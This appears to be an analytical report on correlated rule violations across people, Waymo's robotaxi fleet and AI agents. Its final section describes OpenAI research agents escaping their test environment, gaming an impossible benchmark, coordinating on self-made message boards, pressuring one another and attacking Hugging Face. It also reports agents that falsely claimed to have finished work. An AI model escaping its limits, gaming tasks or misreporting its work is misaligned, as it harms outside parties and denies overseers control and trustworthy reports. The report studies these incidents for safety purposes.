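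Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019) combined 90 studies from 47 countries and found that participants gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. This held when the stakes rose 500-fold and when people made the same kind of report up to 50 times. Repetition alone therefore does not seem to make people less honest, at least over 50 rounds. However, each round offered a new chance at a payment, and repeated failure at an impossible task may have a different effect.

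Surveys of everyday lying show that some people lie far more than others. Serota, Levine and Boster (2010), in *The Prevalence of Lying in America*, asked 1,000 US adults how many lies they had told in the past 24 hours. Sixty percent said none, and 5% reported almost half of all the lies. Respondents may have forgotten some lies or lied about the number, and one day's answers don't show whether someone lies habitually or was having an unusual day.

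Serota, Levine and Docan-Morgan (2022), in *Unpacking Variation in Lie Prevalence*, addressed the second problem by following 632 people, who reported more than 116,000 lies over 91 days. About three-quarters of the participants consistently told few lies. Stable differences between people explained about 58% of the variation in the number of lies, and day-to-day changes within the same person explained the other 42%, so disposition and lapse both matter. Because nearly 90% of the lies were small social ones, the proportions could differ for fraud or sabotage.

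This pattern shapes how organisations deal with misconduct. If a few people commit most of the violations, finding and removing them cuts the total sharply, and hiring many people makes it very unlikely that all of them will be frequent violators. If one of a thousand copies of a model commits a violation, removing it leaves the same tendency in the other 999.

### Programs that failed on the same inputs

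There are good reasons to doubt that people break rules independently of one another, and any dependence makes the contrast with AI copies less sharp. Violations can cluster because people share a disposition or face the same situation (a *common cause*), or because one person's conduct influences another's (*contagion*).

The best-known test of independence came from software engineering. To make critical systems safer, some engineers proposed having several teams write the same program separately, then running all the versions and taking a majority vote. If the versions failed independently, most of them would very rarely be wrong at once.

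For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had students at two American universities write 27 versions of a program from one specification. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version first had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared their answers with a reference program's.

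The versions were reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was about 0.07%. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the versions had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened on about 126 inputs. Eight versions failed together on two of the 1,255 inputs.

The published counts give a correlation ρ of about 0.02 between two versions chosen at random. Even with this low correlation, when one version failed on an input, any other version had nearly a 2% chance of failing on it too, more than 25 times its usual rate.

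In a later analysis of the faults, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) found that some programmers had made the same mistake in reasoning, while others had made different mistakes that happened to affect the same unusual inputs. Some cases are harder than others, and that is enough to make people fail together even if each of them works alone.

Supporters of the voting method objected that students working under loose controls were a poor guide to professional teams. Better controls might well reduce faults, but it is less clear that they would make the remaining faults independent, since professionals also find some cases harder than others. A more serious limitation for this report is that nobody was tempted to break a rule, so the experiment shows only that honest mistakes cluster.

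### Authority, incentives and company

Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments come closer to norm violations. In the one reported in *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (Milgram, 1963), 40 men from the New Haven area believed they were helping with research on learning. An experimenter told each of them to shock another man for every wrong answer, raising the voltage one step each time, from 15 up to 450 volts. The other man was an actor, and the shocks were fake. When a participant hesitated, the experimenter told him to continue. Twenty-six of the 40 (65%) continued to 450 volts.

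Before the experiment, Milgram asked 14 psychology students at Yale to predict the result, and on average they expected about 1% of participants to reach the end. They knew a good deal about how people normally behave but had no experience of people in that situation. A manager who estimates a violation rate from how staff behave under ordinary conditions could be wrong for the same reason.

Milgram then varied the setting, as he described in *Obedience to Authority* (1974). When the experimenter gave orders by telephone, only about one in five participants obeyed to the end. When two actors posing as participants refused to go on, 4 of 40 real participants obeyed to the end. When another person operated the switch and the participant had a secondary role, 37 of 40 stayed until the end. Across similar groups of people, the rate ranged from 10% to more than 90% depending on who gave the orders,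 who else was in the room and what they did.

Later researchers have disputed what the numbers mean. Gina Perry, a psychologist who studied the recordings and archives, found that the experimenter often departed from his script and pressed participants harder than Milgram's reports implied. Many participants may also have seen through the deception. In Milgram's own follow-up survey, only about 56% said they had fully believed the shocks were painful. Perry, Brannigan and colleagues (2020) reanalysed an unpublished study by Milgram's assistant and found that participants who believed the shocks were painful were more likely to disobey. The social psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher have argued that participants continued because they identified with the scientific project, rather than because they surrendered to authority.

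The basic finding has held up better than Milgram's explanation of it. *Replicating Milgram* (Burger, 2009) stopped the procedure at 150 volts for ethical reasons, when 70% of participants were ready to continue, compared with 82.5% at the same point in a comparable version of the original. The disputes make 65% a poor estimate of how many people would knowingly torture a stranger. They weaken the evidence that people in the same situation tend to shift in the same direction less, because that holds whether the shared influence was obedience, enthusiasm for science or a suspicion that the experiment was staged.

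Shared surroundings also matter over much longer periods. Gächter and Schulz (2016), in *Intrinsic Honesty and the Prevalence of Rule Violations across Societies*, gave a die-roll task to 2,568 young people in 23 countries. Participants rolled twice in private and were asked to report only the first roll. A report of one to five earned that many units of money, and a six earned nothing. The average claim would be 2.5 units if everyone were honest, and about 3.5 if everyone reported the better of their two rolls, which bends the rule without inventing a number.

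The researchers compared the claims with a 2003 index of corruption, tax evasion and political fraud in each country, from when the participants were too young to have influenced it. Claims averaged about 3.2 units in countries with less rule-breaking and about 3.5 in countries with more. This small difference is consistent with people learning from the institutions around them how much they may bend a rule, though the 23 countries differ in many other ways. Most people in both groups claimed less than they could have, and most of the variation was between individuals.

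People also influence each other directly. *Collaborative Dishonesty* analyses 87,771 decisions by 10,923 people in tasks where participants can profit by lying together. It reports that group members' behaviour is correlated when they interact repeatedly, and that groups lie more when the financial incentives are high. For individuals, larger rewards increased lying in some experiments where one participant misled another, but made little difference in most die-roll studies. A bonus scheme may therefore do more to make people misbehave in similar ways when they work in teams than when each of them reports alone.

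The human studies can be used to estimate roughly how much correlation a shared influence can produce. When all workers have the same chance of a violation and that chance changes from one occasion to the next, ρ is the variance of the chance divided by p(1 − p), where p is its average. For the hospital staff, suppose everyone on a ward starts work at the same time and compliance falls steadily over the shift. For Milgram's participants, suppose the whole workforce faces the same setting, which is equally likely to be the original, where 65% obeyed, or the one where two other people refused and 10% of participants obeyed.

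| Shared influence | Average chance of a violation or failure | Correlation ρ | Independent workers equivalent to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour of the shift (Dai and colleagues) | 61% | 0.003 | about 270 |
| Difficulty of the input (Knight and Leveson) | 0.07% | 0.02 | about 50 |
| Authority and peers (Milgram) | 37.5% | 0.3 | about 3 |

Each row isolates one influence, so the correlation in a real workplace could be higher. Nurses on a ward, for example, share a manager and habits as well as a shift. But Milgram chose settings that would produce large differences, and few workforces vary that much. The figures show a range of possibilities and are not estimates for any particular employer.

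Even so, they undermine the contrast Reid and colleagues drew between AI agents and "independently minded employees". People's failures are also somewhat correlated, and more so when people share the same training, work towards the same bonus or answer to someone who tells them all to carry on. Employers can reduce this correlation by hiring people from different backgrounds, separating those who do the work from those who check it, and making it safe to refuse, since seeing two others refuse was enough to change what most of Milgram's participants did. A thousand copies of one model should therefore be compared with a workforce whose failures are partly correlated, and the difference will be smallest where an organisation has trained, paid and commanded its people to act alike.

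## Waymo's robotaxis and stopped school buses, 2025–2026

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. A thousand of these cars can run the same software, whereas human drivers differ in habits, eyesight and patience. During the 2025–26 school year, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped to pick up or drop off children. Every US state has a well-known law against this.

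Waymo's software drives cars instead of doing office work, but each car counts as a copy because they all run the same system. The case isolates the effect of copying because persistence plays no part. A car that meets a stopped bus either waits or goes, and nothing suggests that any of these violations followed repeated failed attempts.

### From one video to a recall

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta approached a stopped school bus from a side street. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an inquiry. According to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped at first, then steered around the front of the bus and drove along its left side, past the extended stop arm, while students were getting off on the right. Waymo said that the bus was blocking a driveway the car was leaving and that the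 flashing lights and stop sign were not visible, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*.

When NHTSA opened the inquiry on 17 October, it had only this one incident on file, but it thought earlier ones likely, partly because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week. Because the cars share the same software, film of one in Atlanta is good evidence about those in Texas, which would not be true of human drivers. Footage from Austin soon confirmed this. In FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, the city's school district, Austin ISD, said the Atlanta incident had prompted it to review footage from its own buses. Its bus drivers had reported nothing, but by October the cameras had recorded 12 violations by Waymo cars.

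Waymo's engineers identified a cause that month. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the software has features that keep a car from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. These features had not caused this problem before. A release dated 20 August, which most of the fleet received in mid-September, changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking it, and the car drove on to get out of the way.

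Waymo began installing a correction on 5 November and wrote to the Austin school district (Austin ISD) the same day about its software updates. The district replied on 20 November in *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025). It had recorded 19 violations since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week, including five after Waymo's letter. In one, the car drove past the bus moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road. The district asked Waymo to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., but Waymo declined.

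Those five violations are weaker evidence against the correction than the district's letter implies. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* puts the last of the 19 violations no later than 14 November, and Waymo did not finish updating the fleet until 17 November, so some or all of the five cars may still have been running the old version.

Waymo announced a recall on 5 December and filed it five days later. The recall was only a formal notice of a safety defect, since Waymo owned all 3,067 affected cars and had already updated them. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company said at the time that it believed its recent fixes were sufficient.

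### Violations after the update

In early December, the district lent Waymo its parking lot and seven buses for a four-hour test with two cars (School Transportation News, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*). More violations followed. FOX 7 Austin put the total at 24 by 12 January 2026, including four since 11 December (*Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*). The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) listed another on 14 January (*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers*, 2026), and Talk1370 reported one on 25 March (*NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*).

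On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, covering 2,895 cars, to find out whether the correction was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report, says that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified occurred after Waymo said the update was complete. Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

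NHTSA's statement that most of the incidents it counted came after the software update is hard to reconcile with the public count. If the regulator included the district's first 19 violations, at least 20 more must have followed the update, but news outlets reported about seven. Incidents that Waymo itself reported may explain the difference. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the filing lists eight citations from the Austin district and marks both the manufacturer's count and the total as confidential.

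The update could have made a difference even if a clear majority of the incidents came after it. Austin had about three months of school before the update was complete, while the later period may be nearly a year long, so most incidents could have come afterwards even if the weekly rate had fallen by half.

Both statements can also be true, either because the later incidents were concentrated between November and March or because many of them never led to a citation. In Austin, a complete absence of citations would be significant, because the rate of 1.5 a week that the district reported in November would have produced about 30 over the roughly 20 school weeks between the end of March and early November 2026. It would be less significant elsewhere, since a car can receive a citation only if a camera or a police officer catches it.

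Some of the later violations may have had other causes. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault it had found, all between 25 September and 14 November, but the Austin district alone had recorded 19 violations by then. At least seven of those therefore had another cause, or Waymo had not yet matched them to this one. Phil Koopman, who has worked on autonomous vehicle safety for about 30 years, raises a similar objection in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*. Waymo described cars that yielded and then moved off again too soon, but Koopman points out that many of the cars in the videos did not visibly stop or even slow down.

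### The wrong answer on 12 January

The violation of 12 January 2026 certainly had another cause, at least in part, because a person told the car it could go. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, which relies on video, a school bus stopped at about 7:55 on a clear morning on an undivided road with two through-lanes in each direction. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus from behind.

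The Waymo car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant, a person who advises the cars. While it waited for an answer, a fourth car passed the bus. The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus, and the car behind it did the same. Six vehicles broke the law at that stop, and people were driving five of them.

The software was partly at fault because it could not determine on its own whether it was facing a bus with flashing lights. But it had stopped correctly, and the human check turned that stop into a violation. A human reviewer is meant to catch errors that copies of the software share, but this works only if the reviewer can see the situation well and the system handles a wrong answer safely.

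How often this happens is unknown. In 2026, Senator Markey's office asked seven American companies about their remote assistants, and all seven refused to disclose how often the assistants intervene. The NTSB's findings may also change. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

### Comparing Waymo with other drivers in Austin

Austin allows an unusually good comparison with human drivers, because the school district has cameras on all 519 of its buses. When the district's police decide that a recorded car broke the law, they mail a ticket to its registered owner. They issued more than 7,000 tickets between August 2025 and mid-January 2026, of which 24, or about 0.3%, went to Waymo. Assistant Chief Travis Pickford acknowledged to FOX 7 Austin that this looked like "a small drop in the bucket", but added that about 98% of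 the people ticketed in the first semester had not received a second ticket.

The 98% figure does not show that people learn from a ticket, even if it seems to set them apart from Waymo. Koopman roughly estimates that the cameras caught about 1% of Austin's human drivers. If every driver had a 1% chance of a ticket that semester and tickets had no effect on later driving, only about 0.5% of ticketed drivers would get a second one, because tickets are rare, and 99.5% would appear to have reformed. The actual figure is slightly lower, perhaps because some drivers are more careless or meet buses every day. People may well learn from tickets, but showing it would require comparing the same drivers' behavior before and after a ticket.

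The district also told School Transportation News that under its current camera programme, yearly violations had fallen from 10,000–12,000 to just over 7,000, with fewer repeat offenders. But if the police had already issued 7,000 tickets by January, the total for the full school year may not have fallen.

The claim about Waymo depends on treating it as a single offender. Koopman puts its Austin fleet at 200 cars. No public source identifies which cars the cameras caught, but if the 24 violations were spread at random across the fleet, about 23 cars would have had at least one and only one or two would have had a second. About 94% of the ticketed cars would then have no second ticket, close to the human figure.

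Even if each Waymo car is counted as a separate driver, Waymo's violation rate is much higher than the human rate. Koopman points out that there were 12 violations for every 100 Waymo cars, compared with about one for every 100 human drivers. But a robotaxi spends much more of the day on the road. NHTSA's figures of two million miles a week and an estimated 2,000 cars imply about 1,000 miles a week per car, roughly four times what an ordinary American car covers. Per mile, Waymo's rate would therefore be about three times the human rate, rather than twelve times. If the same miles came from the 3,067 cars in the recall, Waymo's rate would be between four and five times the human rate.

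A different estimate of human violations reverses the result. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) cites a survey-based estimate that American drivers illegally pass school buses 42 million times a year. Americans drive roughly 3.3 trillion miles a year, so this is about 13 violations per million miles. In the 21 weeks to 12 January, 200 robotaxis driving 1,000 miles a week would have covered 4.2 million miles, which gives Waymo about 6 per million. The Austin tickets give only about 2 per million for human drivers, perhaps because staff and police discard doubtful recordings before issuing tickets.

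| Way of counting | Waymo in Austin | Human drivers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tickets per registered owner | 24 | one for about 98% of those ticketed | Waymo far worse |
| Violations per 100 cars or drivers | 12 | about 1 | Waymo about 12 times worse |
| Per million miles, using Austin tickets | about 6 | about 2 | Waymo about 3 times worse |
| Per million miles, using the national survey | about 6 | about 13 | Waymo about twice as good |
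| Per stopped school bus encountered | unknown | unknown | unknown |

Violations per encounter with a stopped bus would be the fairest measure, since mileage includes nights, weekends and roads that no school bus uses. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in January that the cars safely handled "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" nationwide and did so better than human drivers. If Austin had a tenth of the fleet and a tenth of the encounters, and "thousands" means 2,000 to 9,000, the cars there met 200 to 900 buses a week. At 1.5 violations a week, they would have committed one violation every 130 to 600 encounters. But Peña did not say whether an encounter includes driving behind a moving bus, and nobody has published how many human drivers in Austin meet a stopped bus and wait.

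Waymo could supply most of the missing data: how many stopped buses its Austin cars met, how many miles they drove at bus hours, and how many times they passed one without being cited. The district would have to count the human drivers who stopped. Until then, neither Peña's claim that Waymo outperforms people nor the opposite claim is proven. The Austin tickets favour Waymo's critics, since the same cameras recorded Waymo's cars and human drivers on the same streets in the same months.

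### Whether to count the fleet or the car

Koopman counts drivers in two ways, each suited to a different question. He divides the violations by 200 cars to get 12%, but treats Waymo as one driver when he concludes that people are "more trainable".

The number of children who will face a car that fails to stop depends on the failure rate per stopped bus and the number of stopped buses the cars meet, so neither the fleet nor the individual car is the right unit for estimating it.

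A violation by one Waymo car is evidence about how every car with the same software will behave, including cars in other cities, so the fleet is a better unit than the individual car for predicting future violations. Removing one car, like removing one copy of a model, would barely change the risk. The individual car matters only if something is wrong with it alone, such as a dirty sensor.

Even if the fleet is treated as one offender, comparing its record with a single commuter's is unfair because the fleet drives far more miles. At the Austin rate for human drivers, anyone who drove 4.2 million miles would get about eight tickets. Repeat offences by Waymo were therefore to be expected, but its total of about three times that number is evidence against it.

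### One fault and one fix

Waymo estimated in its recall report that 100% of the 3,067 affected cars had the defect. A single software release had given them all the same fault, whereas a bad habit could not spread to 3,067 human drivers within a few weeks. In Austin, the cars committed one or two violations a week, rather than all passing buses on the same morning as in the earlier all-or-none example. The fault mattered only when a car met a stopped bus, and even then the car usually waited.

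This makes the correlation between two cars small when averaged over all encounters. Suppose each car passes 0.5% of stopped buses with a faulty release and 0.1% with a sound one, and the two releases are equally likely to be installed. By the earlier formula, ρ is then about 0.001, less than the figure for nurses who share the same hour of a shift, and 1,000 cars are equivalent to about 430 independent ones. The correlation would be much higher in the arrangement of bus, lanes and traffic that triggers the fault, since any car in that position would probably make the same mistake. Mistakes that come from a shared disposition can therefore look unrelated until someone compares the situations in which they happened.

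A release can also make an old safety record less informative. Waymo's system had passed 100 million miles by July 2025, but the fault appeared only with the 20 August release. Koopman argues that most of those miles are weak evidence about the current software, because earlier versions drove them. A city's drivers rarely change their behaviour that quickly, so last year's rate for human drivers is usually a fair guide to this year's.

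Because the cars run the same software, Waymo was able to send its correction to every affected car in 12 days. No school district could retrain all of its city's drivers in that time, even if it knew exactly what they were doing wrong. But an update can fix only the problems that engineers have understood. If the violations had several causes, correcting one would leave the others in every car, which would fit what happened in Austin that winter. The recall query has not yet established whether that is the explanation.

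A company without a fix yet can still change every car's behaviour by keeping the fleet out of situations where the problem occurs. Waymo refused to do this during school bus hours, but it later took its cars off freeways. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reported on 17 November that the state had issued the order after incidents in construction zones. By the end of that month, Waymo had recalled 4,488 robotaxis over 11 entries into closed freeway lanes. *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) reports that the company had no final remedy, so the cars were staying off freeways for the time being.

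## OpenAI's agents and the impossible tasks, 2026

Persistence was central to an incident at OpenAI in July 2026, though it played no part in Waymo's school bus violations. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Some of the agents could work for days, and many had tasks they could not solve. Without any human telling them to, hundreds of them got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

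OpenAI gave its own account of the incident in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and added detail in a technical report published the same day. It also let in outside investigators. Wijk and Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives an account of what the agents did and why.

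### Tasks that no model had solved

The trouble began two months earlier, with training tasks that OpenAI had accidentally made impossible. On 8 May, an agent without internet access had to complete a spreadsheet from online documents. According to the technical report, it spent a long time looking for another way to reach them and tried to break into a shared OpenAI service. Four days later, an agent that lacked a different file left a note on that service asking other agents to upload it. Others found such notes and added their own, turning the service into an unplanned message board.

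In another training task, an agent earned a reward through behaviour of this kind. It had to publish a post showing a particular time, but the website gave it no way to set the time. The agent gave itself powers over the computer that OpenAI had not intended it to have, then changed the time. OpenAI found that agents probed their surroundings more and more often over one of the training runs that produced the main model in the incident. That model was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release and had trained to be highly persistent and to work with other agents. OpenAI's public model GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the incident, but on a much smaller scale.

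In July both models were taking ExploitGym, a test of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent must use a specified flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of text. For 198 of the tasks (22%), no OpenAI model had ever produced a correct answer. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% were among these 198. If that percentage counts each task once, agents discussed at most 15 of the 700 tasks that an OpenAI model had solved.

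A task that no model has solved may still be possible. Wijk and colleagues report that the creators of ExploitGym think roughly 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited through the specified flaw. If each task has its own program, that would be about 270 to 360 tasks. If the estimate is right, OpenAI's models produced correct answers to 70 or more tasks that have no legitimate solution. They could do this because OpenAI's grader checked only the answer, not how the agent obtained it.

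### The message board and the attack

The agents' traffic brought down the shared service on 4 July. Two days later OpenAI switched to a fresh copy, which erased the agents' message board. The people leading the response had not yet realized it existed. Tests resumed on 7 July, and by the end of 8 July agents had set up two new boards, about five hours apart. The agent that started the second, larger board did not know about the first.

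The agents that rebuilt the board had never used the old one, because they were new runs launched after it had gone. OpenAI notes that it had trained their model while the old board was in use, so the copies may have learned the habit then. The rebuilding is therefore better evidence of a shared disposition that outlasts any single run than of one agent's persistence.

What the agents did next shows their persistence more clearly. Within hours, agents on the larger board had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task, but they kept going. Some had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would also check whether they had used the specified flaw. Many could not have used it, so they looked for ways to make their answers appear honestly earned. According to OpenAI, in many cases they were still working on this days after finding the answer. OpenAI's version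 of the test included no such check, so the extra work could not have raised their scores.

The effort also outlasted individual agents. The agent that had started the larger board passed its notes to a new agent with the same task and a much bigger compute budget, which then directed hundreds of others. A limit on each agent's working time would have ended the first agent's run, but not the project, as long as another agent could take over.

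Wijk and colleagues counted about 1,200 agents on the board between 8 and 13 July, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched and meant to keep apart. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The attack grew rapidly on 11 July and began to fade early the next morning, when a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, probably because an outside process ended their runs. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

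The two accounts differ on what the agents were looking for. OpenAI names the search for solutions as a primary driver. Wijk and colleagues think most agents were looking for information about the grader. They had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model found interest in the grader in 97 of them and interest in solutions or other agents' past attempts in 89. It classified the grader as the main motive for about 60% and solutions or past attempts for about 30%. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications closely, and they note that the two motives are hard to tell apart.

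### Agents that knew, and agents that declined

These models write out their reasoning as they work, so the investigators looked there for signs that the agents recognised a violation. In samples of 10 to 30 transcripts, they found strong evidence that agents knew they were doing something unintended. They found no agent that concluded attacking Hugging Face was part of its task. One agent wrote that the attack was outside the intended scope, then continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

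Other agents declined to take part. OpenAI quotes some that read the board, described the activity as unethical or as plain hacking, and left. Some objected to one particular act. One agent asked the board whether it should email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. Another objected that this would mean manipulating a real person, and the first agent dropped the idea. A third agent avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risk, but kept exploring them.

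Wijk and colleagues concluded that ethical concerns rarely limited what the agents did. In about 1,300 transcripts, they found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried. Some of those agents thought reporting was not their task. Others saw no obvious way to do it, whereas a human employee who discovers a break-in can at least tell a colleague in person.

The evidence for the agents' motives is weaker than the evidence for their numbers. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read most of them, and they caught it making mistakes. At least 7% of the transcripts contain entries agents had falsified, although every case the investigators found was a small test. The count of 1,200 agents is better supported, because the investigators could trace 99 of 100 sampled messages to an agent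 in their data, but the count of 700 attackers depends on GPT-5.6 Sol's classification.

### What 700 out of 1,200 measures

The 58% figure (700 out of 1,200) overstates how often the model attacks outsiders. Agents usually reached the board because they were stuck and had started looking for a way to cheat, while most of those that solved their task or gave up never got there.

The share of agents that attacked Hugging Face varies greatly depending on which agents are counted in the total. In the table below, "tens of thousands" means 20,000 to 90,000. The second row also assumes that OpenAI spread the agents evenly across the 898 tasks and that 93% of the attackers had one of the 198 unsolved ones.

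| Agents counted | Number | Share that joined the attack |
|---|---|---|
| All agents launched | 20,000–90,000 | 0.8–3.5% |
| Agents with a task no model had solved | 4,400–20,000 | 3–15% |
| Agents that used the message board | about 1,200 | about 58% |
| Agents on the board at least four hours before the attack | 533 | over 90% |

The last row, which comes directly from Wijk and colleagues, includes some agents that joined only briefly. It is the best guide to what an agent does once it is stuck, in contact with others and aware of an opening. The 58% is lower partly because many agents on the board had finished or run out of budget before the attack began. Even the first row overstates how often an ordinary office task would lead to something similar, because ordinary work contains fewer impossible tasks and OpenAI ran these tests without the safeguards it uses in its products.

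Most of the stuck agents never used the board. Even if OpenAI launched only 20,000 agents, about 4,400 of them had a task that no model had solved, and only about a quarter of those used the board. OpenAI has not published what the others did. Some may have submitted a wrong answer, run out of budget, or cheated alone.

### Persistence, shared disposition and mutual influence

The agents' persistence, their shared disposition as copies, and their influence on one another could each explain why so many of them broke the same rule in the same week. There is some evidence for each explanation, but all three were mixed together in this incident.

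The best evidence for persistence is that agents were more likely to use the board when OpenAI let them generate more text while reasoning. Some could generate far more than its products allow. Agents were also more likely to use the board on harder tasks. The formula for repeated attempts would predict this even if the agents' willingness to cheat never changed. OpenAI also reports that agents turned to more forbidden methods as time went on, which suggests that the chance of cheating per attempt rose too. Its published figures cannot be used to separate the two effects because they are per run, not per attempt.

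Disposition probably mattered as well, because the two models behaved differently. About 95% of the attackers were copies of the research model and about 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. A search for agents that had used the main board found 1,074 copies of the research model and 122 of GPT-5.6 Sol, so about 62% of the research model's copies on the board joined the attack, compared with about 29% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. This comparison is rough because the two groups may have had different budgets and started at different times. Sharing a model may also have made it easier for agents to cooperate. Wijk and colleagues often saw agents immediately understand messages that seemed far too short to make sense, and suggest this was because the agents were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks.

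Of these causes, only mutual influence can explain the timing. On 11 July the share of active agents on the board that were attacking Hugging Face rose from about 20% to over 90% after one agent reported a way in and another confirmed it. Neither the models nor their tasks changed that morning. But most agents seem to have joined because they learned of the opportunity, without pressure from other agents. Among the 100 that joined in the busiest hour, the classifier labelled 25 as acting on an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 as wanting to help other agents.

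Some agents did give in to pressure from others. One paused after writing that it should not harm real infrastructure without authorisation. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as the missing authorisation. Agents also persuaded others to run experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing, arguing that the results would help hundreds of others. As in Milgram's experiments, peers could also encourage restraint, and the objection to the email is one example.

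The calculation used earlier for Milgram's participants gives a rough estimate of how correlated the agents' violations were. If a group of agents is equally likely to be in the state before the news, when 20% attack, or the state after it, when 90% do, then ρ is about 0.5. At that correlation, 1,000 agents are equivalent to about two independent ones, compared with about three for Milgram's participants. So agents that can talk to one another may be about as correlated as people under strong authority. This estimate applies only to agents already on the board, and it attributes the whole increase to a change in circumstances, though some of it may reflect the passing of time.

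Separating the causes properly would require running the same tasks with smaller budgets, with other models and without a message board. OpenAI has not published such a comparison, though researchers have tested contagion between agents in controlled coding experiments, and Anthropic has rerun one of its own incidents from saved points. The causes most likely amplified one another. Unsolvable tasks and large budgets led agents to look for ways around the rules, their common training led many of them to look in the same places, and the board let hundreds use what one had found. Without the board, many agents would probably still have cheated, but few could have attacked Hugging Face on this scale. Wijk and colleagues think that even very long-running agents of similar ability could not have achieved some of the group's results alone.

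### How tireless agents are

OpenAI said that its agents "rarely gave up", but this case is not enough to conclude that persistence comes naturally to AI. The company did not publish a rate, and the model most responsible was one that it had specifically trained to persist.

After the incident, OpenAI built a test that measures how often a model breaks into systems outside its task while working on ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the standing instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI uses in its products, instead of the lighter, generic instructions it uses when evaluating research models. The technical report describes these experiments as preliminary.

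This result measures violations, not whether an agent gives up, so an agent that spent a week trying only permitted methods would get a perfect score. If the result holds, developers may be able to keep most of an agent's persistence while removing most of the harm it causes.

A 100-fold drop may still be too small for a very large group of agents that can communicate. If one agent in 100 would break out on its own under the lighter instructions, and one in 10,000 under the stricter product setup, a group of 20,000 under the product setup would contain two such agents on average. The chance of at least one would be about 86%. That agent could share its discovery with all the others, although they should be less likely to follow because they would be under the stricter setup too.

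Many users complain of the opposite fault. *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness* (Nolan, 2026) reports a case described by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. A user gave Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, 80 files to check and correct. The agent reported that it had done them all, but it had opened only 11. In a larger audit, Stella Laurenzo, a director in chipmaker AMD's AI group, examined nearly 7,000 Claude Code sessions and concluded in April 2026 that the agent had begun to cut its reasoning short and choose the quickest action over the best one. Anthropic blamed several programming issues, including an attempt to make the model more concise.

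Aditya Singhal, who works on AI agents at Amazon, told Nolan that people who graded models' answers during training tended to prefer long ones, so models learned to keep going. Long answers are expensive, so developers then rewarded brevity, and a model pushed too far that way does less than its user asked. In his account, developers largely determine how long a model keeps trying, sometimes without meaning to.

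Mathematicians have met the same reluctance. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* reports that a model asked for a new proof will often try to get out of the task by pointing out that people have already failed at it. The prompt that led to the proof in the title told the model to spend at least eight hours on the problem before considering giving up, and to divide the work among as many as 64 agents. The users had to ask for the persistence that OpenAI's research model showed without such encouragement.

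An agent can also break a norm with very little persistence, by stopping early and hiding that it has stopped. Nolan notes that OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its coding agent Codex sometimes falsely claimed to have completed extremely difficult or impossible tasks.

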